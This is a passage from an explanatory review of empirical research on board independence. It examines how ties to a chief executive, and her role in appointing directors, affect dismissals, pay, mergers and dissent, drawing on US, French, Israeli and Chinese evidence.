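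The timing makes it hard to believe that the company merely liked the charity, but a company still chooses when to give, and a board that had become lax for some other reason might approve both the gifts and the raise. The evidence on dismissals is weaker. In the draft, companies that gave to charities linked to three or more independent directors were less likely to replace a chief executive after poor stock returns. Cai, Xu and Yang call this evidence "suggestive" in the published version. Masulis and Reza had already concluded in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* that chief executives use company donations to strengthen their ties to independent directors.

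### When connections help

Connections can also make directors better monitors. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, mapped the links among US directors and executives who had served at the same companies. They scored each person on four measures: how many direct contacts the person had, how few steps separated them from everyone else, how often they linked people who were otherwise unconnected, and how well connected their contacts were. They classed a director as powerful if he or she ranked in the top fifth on at least three of the four.

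Between 1998 and 2009, market value relative to assets was about 6.6% higher at companies where most directors were independent and most of those were powerful. Having more independent directors made no difference by itself. Companies with powerful independent boards also made fewer value-destroying acquisitions, manipulated earnings less and dismissed more chief executives after poor performance.

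To explain this, Fogel and colleagues draw on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. Many volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But when a second psychologist came in, criticized the experiment and left, the volunteers stopped obeying. Objections from a fellow volunteer had a smaller effect. Fogel and colleagues think most directors defer to the chief executive in a similar way, and that it takes a director of comparable standing to stop them from deferring.

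Sudden deaths help to rule out the explanation that successful companies find it easier to recruit well-connected people. Share prices fell significantly when a powerful independent director died, but not when other independent directors did. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of useful business contacts rather than of a strict monitor, so the finding on dismissals is better evidence for oversight.

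These results don't contradict Hwang and Kim's, because Fogel and colleagues counted a director's ties to the whole business world rather than to one chief executive. A director with hundreds of contacts has little need for any one chief executive's favor, but is also more likely to have a friend in common with the company's chief executive. Balsam and colleagues would count a director with such a friend as indirectly tied to the chief executive, and their results suggest that the director would be lenient. Neither study shows which tendency is stronger in a director who fits both descriptions.

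Ties appear more beneficial in studies of company survival and performance than in studies of dismissal. Researchers in Belfast, Bristol and East Anglia compared 272 British companies that failed in the 16 years from 1999 with 272 healthy ones of similar size in the same sectors. According to Board Agenda's *Directors social networks reduce risk of corporate failure* (2022), failure was less likely when the board had a large social network, and also when the nominating committee was not independent. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the view that management's influence over appointments must do harm. However, well-connected directors may avoid struggling companies or leave them early, so a large network could be a result of a company's health.

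The French evidence on performance is contradictory. Nguyen found that companies with closely connected boards were more likely to underperform than to outperform. Van Appelghem, Blum and Nguyen (2017), in *Can CEO-directors ties enhance firm performance?*, studied companies in a leading French share index from 2007 to 2011 and found that ties formed through education were associated with better performance, particularly at companies with strong growth prospects. This is roughly consistent with the friendly-board theory, since a growing company has more decisions that need advice. Good average performance doesn't show that directors are strict, because a board can give a chief executive excellent advice for years and still be slow to dismiss her when she fails.

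### Being close and being chosen

The studies of co-option ask, in effect, whether the chief executive chose a director, and the studies of ties ask whether the two are close. Directors can be either without being the other. Suppose that a hundred directors fall into four groups, each represented by one invented person:

| | The chief executive chose the director | Someone else chose the director |
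|---|---|---|
| **Close to the chief executive** | Anna, an old college friend whom she proposed (30 directors) | Ben, who joined before she arrived and whose museum the company now supports (10 directors) |
| **Not close to the chief executive** | Carla, a stranger whom she picked from a search firm's list (10 directors) | David, a stranger whom another director proposed (50 directors) |

A researcher would compare Ben with David to measure the effect of closeness alone, and Carla with David to measure the effect of being chosen. But most studies of ties don't record who chose each director, so they compare Anna and Ben with Carla and David.

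Suppose that closeness to the chief executive has no effect, but directors she chose go easy on her 40% of the time and the rest do so 10% of the time. If she chose 30 of the 40 close directors and 10 of the 60 others, the close directors would go easy on her 32.5% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the others. A researcher who knew only about the ties would find that close directors were more than twice as lenient, and might blame friendship for a difference that came entirely from the appointment.

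The opposite error is also possible. If only closeness to the chief executive mattered, with the same percentages, the directors she chose would go easy on her 32.5% of the time and the others 15%. A researcher who knew only who had appointed each director would then wrongly attribute the difference to her having chosen them.

The size of the error depends on how often chief executives choose people they are already close to. In *External Networking* (2012), Fracassi and Tate found that powerful chief executives are more likely to add directors with existing ties to them. Hwang and Kim found a small shift in the same direction across 81 changes of chief executive. The average share of socially dependent directors fell from 27.2% to 25.0% when a new chief executive took over, then rose to 28.4% by the third year, an increase of less than half a seat on a board of twelve.

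Handpicked directors and directors with ties to the chief executive seem to overlap even less in Ferri and colleagues' records, where only about a quarter of executives' picks had a direct link to the chief executive. Many handpicked directors would then have no such ties, but the records leave out friendships. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2003 review of British boards in which almost half of the outside directors surveyed had got their seats through personal contacts or friendships, and only 4% had been formally interviewed.

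If the chief executive also chose many of the directors with ties, studies of ties may be measuring the effect of that choice. If she chose few of them, the studies are measuring something else, and their results can't be applied to strangers she picks. Either way, the studies can't show how a director like Carla would behave, and a chief executive who wanted to satisfy a strict independence test would have good reason to pick someone like her.

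A few results bear on the groups separately. Cai, Xu and Yang found that donations to directors' charities were more frequent and larger when the director had joined the board before the chief executive took her job. These directors are like Ben, since she was not yet chief executive when they were appointed. The link between donations and pay also held after the researchers controlled for social ties and for directors who joined under her. Closeness can therefore go with leniency even when the chief executive did not choose the director.

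Khanna and colleagues found the reverse for fraud, where appointments mattered but ties from school, work or clubs did not. Donations and appointments give a director something of value now, whereas a shared school does not. Both results would make sense if directors respond mainly to what the chief executive does for them, but Hwang and Kim's results on pay suggest that similarity to the chief executive matters too.

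## Natural experiments from deaths, retirements and rule changes

Natural experiments can help show whether a board full of the chief executive's friends lets a company decline, or whether a company already in decline appoints her friends because few other people will serve.

### What a death or a new rule can reveal

Suppose a director who is a friend of the chief executive dies, and the company's value rises from 100 to 110 over the next few years. Some of the rise may come from a growing market or a new director's energy. If the value of companies that lost a director with no such tie rose from 100 to 103 over the same period, the remaining 7 points are the estimated effect of losing the tie. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

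The calculation is correct only if the timing of the deaths is unrelated to the companies' prospects and the two groups of companies would have followed the same trend without the deaths. The connected directors must also have brought nothing else important that the unconnected directors lacked. If friends of chief executives also tend to be bankers, the 7 points could be the effect of losing a banker.

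Researchers use new rules in a similar way. Companies that already comply form the comparison group, and researchers measure how much more the others change. A regulator picks the date, but the companies' earlier choices determine which of them must change. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

### When a connected director leaves

In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) applied this reasoning to 2,083 US companies and their 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. They called a director connected if the director and the chief executive served together at another company, had worked at the same company in the past, had graduated from the same school within a year of each other, or helped run the same club or charity. About 16% of directors had such a tie in a given year.

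Simple comparisons between boards can mislead. In 2001, 56% of Citigroup's directors had ties to its chief executive, Sandy Weill, many of them through Travelers, which he had run before it combined with Citi. The merger had brought these friends onto the board, but a researcher might conclude that boards friendly to the chief executive approve more mergers.

Companies with powerful chief executives appointed more directors who had ties to the chief executive. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by counting the provisions that protect managers from removal. An increase of one standard deviation in that count was associated with 18% more ties among new outside directors, which is only about one extra tie for every fifty appointments because new directors had few ties to begin with. The pattern also held for club and charity ties alone. A chief executive probably learns less about a person's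 ability at a charity than at work, so better knowledge of the candidates is less likely to explain the pattern.

To find out whether the ties did harm, Fracassi and Tate studied independent directors who died or who retired at or after the company's mandatory retirement age. There were 101 deaths, 17 of them of connected directors, and 866 retirements, 134 of them of connected directors. They left out the deaths and retirements of chief executives, because a new leader changes much else.

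Over roughly three years, the company's market value relative to its assets rose by about 10% when a connected director left and by about 1% when an unconnected one did. The table gives the difference between the two groups, measured over a slightly longer period. All the estimates except the one for deaths also adjust for the company's size, debt and board.

| Departures compared | Extra rise in value when the director was connected | Statistical significance |
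|---|---|---|
| All deaths and retirements | About 7% | At the 10% level |
| At companies with weak shareholder rights | About 10% | At the 5% level |
| At companies with strong shareholder rights | About 4% | Not significant |
| Deaths only | About 6% | Not significant (*p* = 0.125) |

Deaths are a better natural experiment than retirements because people rarely choose when they die. But with only 17 connected deaths, chance could easily produce a difference of this size, so the main result depends on the retirements.

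Retirements are less random than deaths because some directors stay past the official age, so they and the company have a say in when they go. A friend of the chief executive might stay on to support her through a bad period and leave once a recovery is in sight. The company's value would then rise after the departure even if the friendship had done no harm. Fracassi and Tate report in the *Internet Appendix for External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012) that performance did not predict retirements. But their test pools all retirements, and only about 15% of those are by connected directors.

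Value had also begun to rise in the year before the departures. Fracassi and Tate suggest that a sick director may stop taking part before dying. This explanation fits deaths better than retirements, although value could also rise before a scheduled retirement because investors can anticipate it.

Fracassi and Tate also compared each company that lost a connected director with similar companies that had as many connected directors and lost none. The estimates were again about 6% to 8%, so the result is unlikely to come from an odd comparison group. This check doesn't address the timing of retirements.

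Connected directors also sat on more boards and had more experience in finance, so when they left, firms lost their contacts and experience as well as their tie to the chief executive. Those other losses probably don't explain the gain. Fogel and colleagues found that share prices fell when well-connected independent directors died, so the loss of contacts should have lowered value.

Ties to the chief executive probably reduce a company's value on average, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With so few connected departures, only a large estimate could reach statistical significance, so the true figure is probably below 7%. The difference between companies with weak and strong shareholder rights is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it was not significant when Fracassi and Tate tested it directly.

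The study examines how close directors are to the chief executive, not whether she selected them. The average director in the data had served for eight years and the average chief executive for five, so many of the departing directors probably joined before she took office. Fracassi and Tate also say they can't tell why connected directors are lenient. They may fear losing a friend or a future job, or they may think as she does.

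### Mergers under connected boards

Chief executives often initiate acquisitions, but the board must approve them, so acquisitions are a good place to look for weak oversight. Fracassi and Tate found that a company's odds of making a bid in a given year rose by about 15% when its share of connected independent directors rose by one standard deviation. When they used only changes due to deaths and retirements, the same increase raised the probability of a bid by 16 percentage points, from an average of 26%, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

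To test whether acquisitions benefited shareholders, Fracassi and Tate examined the share price reaction to 601 bids, each worth at least a tenth of the bidder's market value. Over three days, the shares of bidders with more connected boards fell by 0.81%, while those of other bidders rose by 0.15%. Bids by companies with more connected boards lost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. Share prices fell by about 1.3% where the board was well connected and shareholder rights were weak. Where shareholder rights were strong, prices hardly moved, whether or not the board was connected.

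The dollar figures make the effect look larger than it is. Companies with more connected boards had almost three times the average assets of the others, and the same percentage fall is a larger dollar loss at a larger company. The percentage gap is about one point and is significant only at the 10% level. The price comparison is also an ordinary correlation that doesn't use the deaths and retirements, so companies with more connected boards may make poor bids for some other reason.

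Fracassi and Tate estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in ties lowers the median company's value by $499 million, and they calculate that one extra bad merger would cost roughly as much. But the average merger loss they use mostly reflects losses at much larger companies. The market valued the median company's assets at about $3.7 billion, so a merger that caused a 0.81% fall would cost its shareholders at most $30 million. Mergers can therefore explain only a small part of the estimated loss at a typical company. Either connected directors also approve many other bad decisions, or the estimate of the total loss is too high.

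The reforms after 2002 did not reduce these ties. Boards became more independent by the official definition, but until 2007 the share of independent directors with ties to the chief executive stayed roughly constant, and companies kept appointing such directors at about the same rate.

### Taking nominations away from the chief executive

Deaths and retirements change how close a board is to the chief executive, whereas the 2003 stock exchange rules gave independent directors formal control of nominations. Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used the rules to test whether this control makes boards more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive.

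Before the rules, many companies already had a majority of independent directors but had the chief executive, another manager or a gray director on the nominating committee. These companies had to change the committee but not the board's majority. This let Guo and Masulis separate the effect of an independent nominating committee from that of an independent board.

They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and classified them by which rules they met at the end of 2001. They matched each company that failed a rule with companies in the same industry that met it but had seemed about equally likely to fail it. The table shows what happened when a company's share return fell from the 75th percentile to the 25th.

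| Rule that the company failed in 2001 | Rise in the chance of a forced departure, before the rules | Extra rise after the rules, relative to companies that already complied |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| Fully independent nominating committee | 1.7 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |

In each case, the extra response was larger than the response before the rules. Results based on operating profit instead of share returns were similar, with extra rises of 2.0 and 2.1 points.

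The effect of making the nominating committee independent also appeared among companies that already had an independent majority, and it was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Guo and Masulis found no significant effect from making the audit and pay committees independent. If outrage after Enron's collapse had made boards stricter, it is hard to see why the difference would depend on the nominating committee and not the other two.

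The separate effect of an independent majority is less certain. About 95% of the companies that lacked such a majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, so very few had to change only the board. Some of the 2.4 points may therefore be due to the change in the committee.

The companies that had to change were also smaller, faster growing and more volatile than the rest, and matching may not have removed all the effects of these differences. The period after the rules includes the financial crisis of 2008, which might have hit volatile companies harder and led their boards to dismiss more chief executives. But Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, used data ending in 2006 and also found that departures depended more on results at companies that had to make their boards independent, although the overall rate of departures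 did not rise significantly. The crisis is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Guo and Masulis suggest two ways in which the nominating committee could matter. A chief executive with no seat on it has less chance to put friends on the board and less power to deny a troublesome director another term. The first effect requires new directors, but the second could make existing directors stricter at once, including those who owe her their seats. If directors mainly went easy on her out of gratitude, changing the committee should have had little effect until new directors joined. Guo and Masulis's comparison of averages before and after the rules doesn't separate these explanations, so some of what looks like gratitude to a chief executive may be fear of losing the seat.

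### Loyal executives in place of loyal directors

Chief executives can respond to a stricter board by changing their management teams. Kim and Lu studied these changes at 1,035 companies, about a sixth of which lacked a majority of independent directors in 2001. For each company, they counted how many of the four highest-paid executives below the chief executive had reached that rank during her tenure.

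At the companies that had to change their boards, this share was 38% in 2001. The rule raised it by about 9 percentage points relative to the companies that already complied, or roughly one extra appointee for every three companies. The new appointees also had more ties to the chief executive from earlier jobs, schools and organizations. Most of the executives who dropped out of the top four between 2001 and 2004 were still with the company in 2004 (327 of 455). In most cases, the chief executive seems to have placed her own people above them.

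Kim and Lu's explanation builds on the friendly-board theory, in which a chief executive tells a strict board less. Other senior executives also know what is going on and could tell the directors, but they are less likely to if the chief executive chose them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect at about the same time and might have caused the change instead. Kim and Lu tested this with companies controlled by a dominant shareholder group, which had to obey the Act but not the exchanges' board rule. The share of appointees did not rise at these companies, but it did rise at 30 small companies that had to obey the board rule and were exempt from the Act's most burdensome section. Thirty companies is a very small sample, but the two tests together are good evidence that the board rule caused the change.

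Kim and Lu then divided the companies that had to change their boards by whether the chief executive's ties to independent directors had increased between 2001 and 2004. The share of executives whom the chief executive had appointed rose only where those ties had not increased. The published version, *Executive Suite Independence*, also reports this pattern. The pattern suggests that chief executives turn to loyal executives as substitutes when they can't get friendly directors. It also resembles the shift from business ties to social ones that Kim found on audit committees.

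The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence that the rule changed management teams. The exchanges required boards to change, but each company chose whether to appoint the chief executive's friends as its new directors. Companies that chose friends may have differed in other ways that also kept their management teams from changing. Kim and Lu also found only weak evidence that the rule increased ties to directors. The increase was significant at the 10% level in one sample and not significant in the other.

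If substitution does occur, a stricter definition of independence will achieve less than intended. For example, if the exchanges disqualified directors with social ties to the chief executive, she would have more reason to surround herself with loyal executives. The new directors would depend on those executives for information, and might learn too late that they should dismiss her, even if they were willing to do so. Also giving directors their own sources of information, such as regular private meetings with managers below the top team, would make this response less useful to her.

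However, chief executives' countermeasures do not seem to have cancelled out the reform's effect. Guo and Masulis measured dismissals from 2005 onwards, after many chief executives had had time to rearrange their teams, and still found that boards responded more strongly to poor results.

A loyal team is not always bad for shareholders. Kim and Lu found that at companies that are hard for outsiders to understand, such as those with few analysts and many intangible assets, larger increases in the chief executive's appointees after the rule were associated with higher profits and company value. They found no such association at companies that are easy for outsiders to understand. But a chief executive who is doing well may find it easier to promote her own people, so the better results could have come first. Kim and Lu nevertheless conclude that regulators should consider letting companies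 either comply with a governance standard or explain why they don't, as many European countries do.

### The directors who lost their seats

Guo and Masulis's results appear to conflict with those of Coles and colleagues, who used the same exchange rules to argue that co-option weakens the link between poor returns and dismissal. Most of the independent directors whom companies recruited to satisfy the rules counted as co-opted, yet the boards that had to recruit them became stricter.

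The two results can both be right if the people who left the board were more lenient than those who joined. In Kim and Lu's data, independent directors rose from 36% of the board in 2001 to 56% in 2004 at the companies that had to change, while the size of the board barely changed. Gray directors fell from 33% to 20%, and executives from 32% to 25%. The newcomers therefore mostly replaced people who had business ties to the company or worked for it. An independent director who joins under the chief executive may well be stricter than a gray director whose firm depends on the company's business, but more lenient than an independent director who joined before the chief executive took office.

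The evidence from the rule on board majorities thus supports replacing gray directors and executives with independent ones, but it doesn't show how an independent director picked by the chief executive compares with one picked by someone else. The best evidence on that question comes from companies that already had an independent majority but had to reform their nominating committees. At those companies, reducing the chief executive's control over nominations made dismissals depend more on results.

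## Experiments with directors, surveys, and records of votes and minutes

Statistical studies mostly measure what a whole board did, such as dismissing a chief executive or raising her pay. They can't show how an individual director weighed the decision or whether anyone objected. Some researchers have therefore tested directors in experiments, surveyed them about their colleagues, or read the few board minutes and voting records available to outsiders. A trial over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla also produced evidence about how a group of directors dealt with him.

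### A friend's bonus

Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, gave 56 experienced directors of US companies a hypothetical decision. Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* describes the task. A biotechnology company expected profits of about $800 million, $5 million less than analysts had forecast, and could save that much only by cutting its $40 million research budget. Management estimated that each $1 million cut would add one percentage point to the chance of losing ground to competitors.

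A $5 million cut would meet the analysts' forecast. A $10 million cut would bring profits to $810 million, the level at which the chief executive received a bonus of 30% of base pay.

The researchers told about a third of the directors that they had no personal connection to the chief executive. They told the rest that they were the chief executive's friend. Half of these supposed friends were told that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, management and shareholders, and half were told that they had not.

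| Relationship to the chief executive | Average cut | Directors who cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | $3.53 million | 6% |
| Undisclosed friendship | $5.83 million | 28% |
| Disclosed friendship | $9.71 million | 62% |

On average, directors who weren't friends with the chief executive cut too little to meet the forecast, while those with a disclosed friendship cut almost enough to trigger the bonus. Endogeneity can't explain the difference, because the researchers decided which directors had a friend as chief executive.

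The groups were small, however. The published percentages and averages fit groups of 17, 18 and 21. If those sizes are right, 1 of the 17 directors with no friendship made the large cut, compared with 5 of the 18 with an undisclosed friendship and 13 of the 21 with a disclosed one. The gap between friends and non-friends is too wide to put down to chance, but it comes mostly from the disclosed friendships. The directors with undisclosed friendships did not clearly differ from those with none. Even the gap between disclosed and undisclosed friendships would arise by chance alone in about one in twenty such experiments.

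### How disclosure could make favoritism worse

Directors who disclosed a friendship with the chief executive showed less restraint, although investors and regulators usually expect disclosure to restrain a director who has a conflict of interest. The researchers' explanation is that disclosure made directors feel they had a moral license to reward the chief executive, according to Harvard Business Review's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014).

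Psychologists have found this kind of licensing in other settings. *Moral Licensing and Disclosure*, a study of board members' decisions about accounts, cites an experiment in which people behaved less generously after writing about a time they had helped somebody. In one version of the theory, people feel that their good deeds make up for bad ones. In another, a good deed changes how people see their later actions. For example, a director who has disclosed a friendship may see a favor to the friend as an honest business judgment.

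Another possibility is that hiding a friendship made directors more careful, rather than disclosure making them more lenient. Directors in the undisclosed group knew they were hiding a friendship and may have feared that someone would find out. Directors with a disclosed friendship may also have assumed that their colleagues knew about it and didn't object to their taking part.

*Moral Licensing and Disclosure* offers some support for licensing, because nobody in its experiment had a friendship to hide. In the experiment, 157 board members considered a manager's request to hire another expert because an outside expert's valuation would make the company miss a financial target. The board members knew that the new valuation would let the company meet the target, and they answered on a scale from −5 (reject) to 5 (approve).

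The average answer was −0.99, so board members leaned towards refusing. They were significantly more willing to approve if the auditor or the public would learn of their decision. Informing both had no greater effect than informing the auditor alone.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because missing the target would also have deprived shareholders of certain benefits. Some board members may have approved the request because they thought shareholders would want it, and may have been glad for shareholders to know. The researchers mailed the case to 2,500 people and only 7% replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

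Rose and colleagues' second experiment used MBA students to test how investors react to disclosure. The students, acting as shareholders, were more likely to agree with the cuts to research when they knew about the friendship. If real investors react the same way, disclosure makes directors more lenient and shareholders less suspicious of them.

Friendship doesn't affect all directors this way. *Director Friendships With The CEO* (Norman, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with directors of non-profit organizations. Those who had never sat on a corporate board did less to help a chief executive who was a friend than one who was not, and disclosure made them no more willing to help. Those who had also been corporate directors favored the friend, and did so more after disclosure. Directors may learn on corporate boards that friends look after each other, or corporate boards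 may recruit people who already think so. Either way, the effect of friendship seems to depend on what directors believe their role requires.

### From the imaginary board to a real one

A hypothetical case leaves out much of what a real director would consider. Nobody could sue the participants or vote them out, and they gained nothing by pleasing the chief executive. They knew of the friendship only because the researchers had told them. Real friends have done each other favors for years and may know how able the chief executive is. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate what directors do for real friends. It also varied only how close the directors were to the chief executive, so it can't show how a stranger she had picked would behave.

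The main result agrees with the statistical studies in which boards with ties to the chief executive were more generous to her. But the result on disclosure seems to conflict with Balsam and colleagues' suggestion that directors with visible ties to the chief executive limit her pay for fear of outrage.

Both results could be right, because the directors in the experiment were voting on whether to approve a smaller research budget, not on pay. The bonus terms were already fixed, and shareholders would probably see the smaller budget as ordinary cost control. Disclosure may discourage directors from doing obvious favors for a friend without discouraging less visible ones.

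Ferri and colleagues' proposal for an annual table showing who recommended each director could have a similar drawback. Investors would learn more, but directors listed as the chief executive's picks might feel freer to side with her. However, a recommendation differs from a friendship, and none of these experiments tested what happens when a company discloses who recommended a director.

### Who resembles whom

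The management scholar James Westphal and his co-authors have studied relations between directors and chief executives since the 1990s, often through surveys. In *Who Shall Govern?* (1995), Westphal and Edward Zajac found that new directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to the existing directors when the board was more powerful. They also found that chief executives who were more similar to their boards tended to have more generous pay contracts.

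The pattern suggests that the chief executive and the board each try to bring in people like themselves. If boards simply recruited the people a company needed, the balance of power between the two should not affect whom the new directors resemble. The result on pay agrees with what Hwang and Kim later found at the largest US companies. Neither study can separate leniency from honest agreement, since directors who share the chief executive's background may sincerely think she is worth more.

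Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, found that social ties between chief executives and outside directors could improve a company's performance, because they led the two to exchange advice more often. Adams and Ferreira's friendly-board theory predicts this benefit. Westphal's result conflicts with Fracassi and Tate's finding that a company's value rose after a director with ties to the chief executive left.

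The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Researchers can tell from the frequency of advice that a chief executive is talking to her directors, which is the first step in Adams and Ferreira's argument, but not whether those directors would dismiss her. Fracassi and Tate measured the net effect of everything connected directors do. That effect could be negative even if the directors give good advice, because weak oversight could lower a company's value by more than the advice raises it.

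### Shunning and flattery

Directors may also defer to a chief executive because of how other directors would treat them if they didn't. Westphal and Poonam Khanna examined this in 2003 using a large survey and interviews. Westphal and Stern (2006) summarize the results in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*. After directors helped limit a chief executive's control at one company, for example by changing the structure of the board, their colleagues on other boards invited them to fewer informal meetings, asked for their advice less often and were less likely to build on what they said.

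Directors could be shunned no matter who had proposed them, so the shunning supports the reputational account of why directors go easy on chief executives rather than the one based on gratitude. Pressure from large investors didn't reduce the shunning, and may have increased it as corporate leaders united against that pressure. Guo and Masulis's results suggest that formal rules work better than pressure, since boards responded more strongly to poor returns after the stock exchanges gave independent directors control of nominations.

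Westphal and Stern then studied how managers get outside board seats. They surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies about ingratiation, which they defined as flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and doing personal favors. Managers who ingratiated themselves with their own chief executive were more likely to get a seat both at other companies where that chief executive was a director and at companies to which the chief executive was indirectly connected through other boards.

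For people seeking board seats, ingratiation partly made up for the lack of an elite education or social background. Those from outside the elite had to be especially deferential to be appointed, so a more diverse board may be no more willing to challenge a chief executive.

Westphal and Stern think that deference is partly a character trait, so a manager who flatters one chief executive will probably flatter the next. Ferri and colleagues' voting records seem to contradict this, because directors picked by chief executives had drawn about as much opposition on earlier boards as other directors had. But Ferri and colleagues left out first-time directors, and many of the managers Westphal and Stern studied were presumably looking for their first outside board seat. Chief executives may therefore pick deferential newcomers even if the experienced directors they pick are no more deferential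 than other directors.

Existing directors can gain further seats in the same way. In *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, Westphal and Stern (2007) used a survey of 760 outside directors at US companies. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), the directors came from a random sample of the Forbes 500 and reported how they behaved towards colleagues and how colleagues behaved towards them. Westphal and Stern then tracked for two years whether the directors gained seats at companies where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee.

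Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* reports that the researchers concluded the most efficient way to gain such seats was to ingratiate oneself with these colleagues and stay out of efforts to control management. Women and members of ethnic minorities were less likely to be appointed. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they got less credit for doing good things and were sanctioned more for breaking the board's norms.

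This study relies on directors' own reports of their behavior, which may be inaccurate because few people count how often they flatter a colleague and some would rather not admit it. Asking directors about their colleagues' behavior as well gives a partial check. The appointment data don't depend on anyone's memory, and the researchers controlled for friendship and management experience. Still, a director who agrees readily and does favors may be pleasant to work with, and a nominating committee could value that without wanting a weak monitor.

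The surveys may also describe a business elite that has since dispersed. For most of the twentieth century, a small "inner circle" of people sat on many large US boards at once. Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies stopped preferring these directors in the 2000s and that the inner circle disappeared. A director who annoys one chief executive is now less likely to meet that executive's friends on other boards, so shunning may harm directors less than it did when Westphal and Khanna studied it. Boards still recruit through personal contacts, as Cai and colleagues found for 2003 to 2014, so a candidate may still need the goodwill of someone already on the board.

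### Minutes from Israeli boardrooms

Companies rarely let researchers read their board minutes. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, who also helped develop the bargaining theory, obtained a year's minutes from each of several companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Their 2013 paper, *What do boards really do?*, covers eleven companies. The NBER's summary of the working paper, of the same title, gives the number as nine, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. The companies ranged from a few dozen employees to more than 10,000.

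In Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's working paper *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), 67% of the issues that boards discussed concerned supervision of management rather than business decisions. But boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, and in 99% of cases management presented only one option.

Boards were sometimes active. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or did not vote as the chief executive wanted.

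A low rate of dissent in board minutes is consistent with both strong and weak oversight. Suppose two chief executives each have 100 proposals, ten of which are bad. One has a strict board, knows it would reject the bad ones, and presents only the other 90. The second has a deferential board that approves all 100. The minutes of both companies will show no disagreement. Researchers therefore have to find out what makes the rate of dissent rise or fall.

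Because the government was the controlling shareholder, the chief executives of these companies probably had less say over who joined the board than those of most US companies. If so, directors seldom disagree with a chief executive even when she did not choose them. That would fit Joseph Bower's view that directors regard overruling a chief executive as close to dismissing her. Managers of state-owned companies may also settle disputes with government officials before a meeting, in which case the minutes would not record them.

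The lack of alternatives is easier to interpret, because a board that sees only one option depends heavily on whoever prepared it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) describes research on boards that had another source of information through directors' ties to other executives at the company. These boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. The ties were more valuable where outsiders found the company hard to understand and where the connected directors had more influence on the board.

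Ties to the chief executive usually have the opposite effect on dismissals, so directors with connections inside a company are probably not lenient merely because they feel they belong there. Which executive they are close to seems to matter more. The finding also supports Kim and Lu's explanation that chief executives facing stricter boards promote loyal subordinates because those subordinates are less likely to tell directors what has gone wrong.

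### Dissent after the appointing chair leaves

China requires its listed companies to disclose when directors dissent, so researchers can see who objected and when. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna used these disclosures to test whether independent directors avoid dissenting because of their relationship with the board chair. In Chinese companies, the chair is generally more influential than the chief executive and represents top management, so voting against a board proposal usually means opposing the chair.

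One study found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. The reciprocity theory predicts this, because the person to whom the director owed the seat is gone. A director who avoids conflict by temperament, or who agrees with management, would have no reason to change when the chair left.

The result is also similar to Coles and colleagues' finding that boards respond more strongly to poor returns when more of their independent directors joined before the current chief executive. Most of those directors joined under a chief executive who had since left. But Coles and colleagues could observe only whole boards, while Ma and Khanna had the votes of individual directors.

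Dissent was also more likely in the 60 days before a chair left. If directors kept quiet purely out of gratitude, they should have stayed quiet while the chair was still on the board. Ma and Khanna compare the relationship to a game that has reached its last round. Directors and chairs exchange favors because each expects more later, and that expectation fades as the departure approaches.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chair's future goodwill is worth 10 to a director and that speaking out is worth 3, in reputation or a clear conscience. If the chair has a 90% chance of staying, speaking out puts goodwill worth 9 at risk, so the director keeps quiet. If the chance is only 10%, the goodwill at risk is worth 1, so the director speaks out despite being just as grateful to the chair.

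Some of what looks like directors' gratitude may therefore be concern about what the person who appointed them can still do. Guo and Masulis's results suggest something similar, since taking a chief executive off the nominating committee may make existing directors stricter by reducing her power over their seats. Both studies imply that it matters who can reappoint or remove a director, not only who first appointed them.

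The rise in dissent around a chair's departure may have other explanations. A chair may leave because the company is in trouble, which also gives directors more to object to. This could explain the rise before the departure and some of the rise afterwards. Directors may also dissent after the departure because they remain loyal to the old chair and dislike the successor's changes, rather than because they are overseeing the company more strictly.

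Ma and Khanna report in their working paper that dissenting directors tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly. The published disclosures therefore seldom show how serious the disagreement behind an objection was.

### The price of a vote against

Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, used votes at Chinese companies from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors who sat on the same board and considered the same proposal. If two independent directors vote for a proposal and a third votes against it, the company's condition can't explain the difference, because it was the same for all three. This avoids the problem that troubled companies may both lose their chairs and provoke dissent. The comparison doesn't remove other differences between the directors, such as their expertise.

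Directors with more reason to care about their careers, judged by their age and the value of their reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more board seats at other companies and were less likely to be penalized by regulators. This supports Fama and Jensen's argument that directors benefit from being known as strict monitors.

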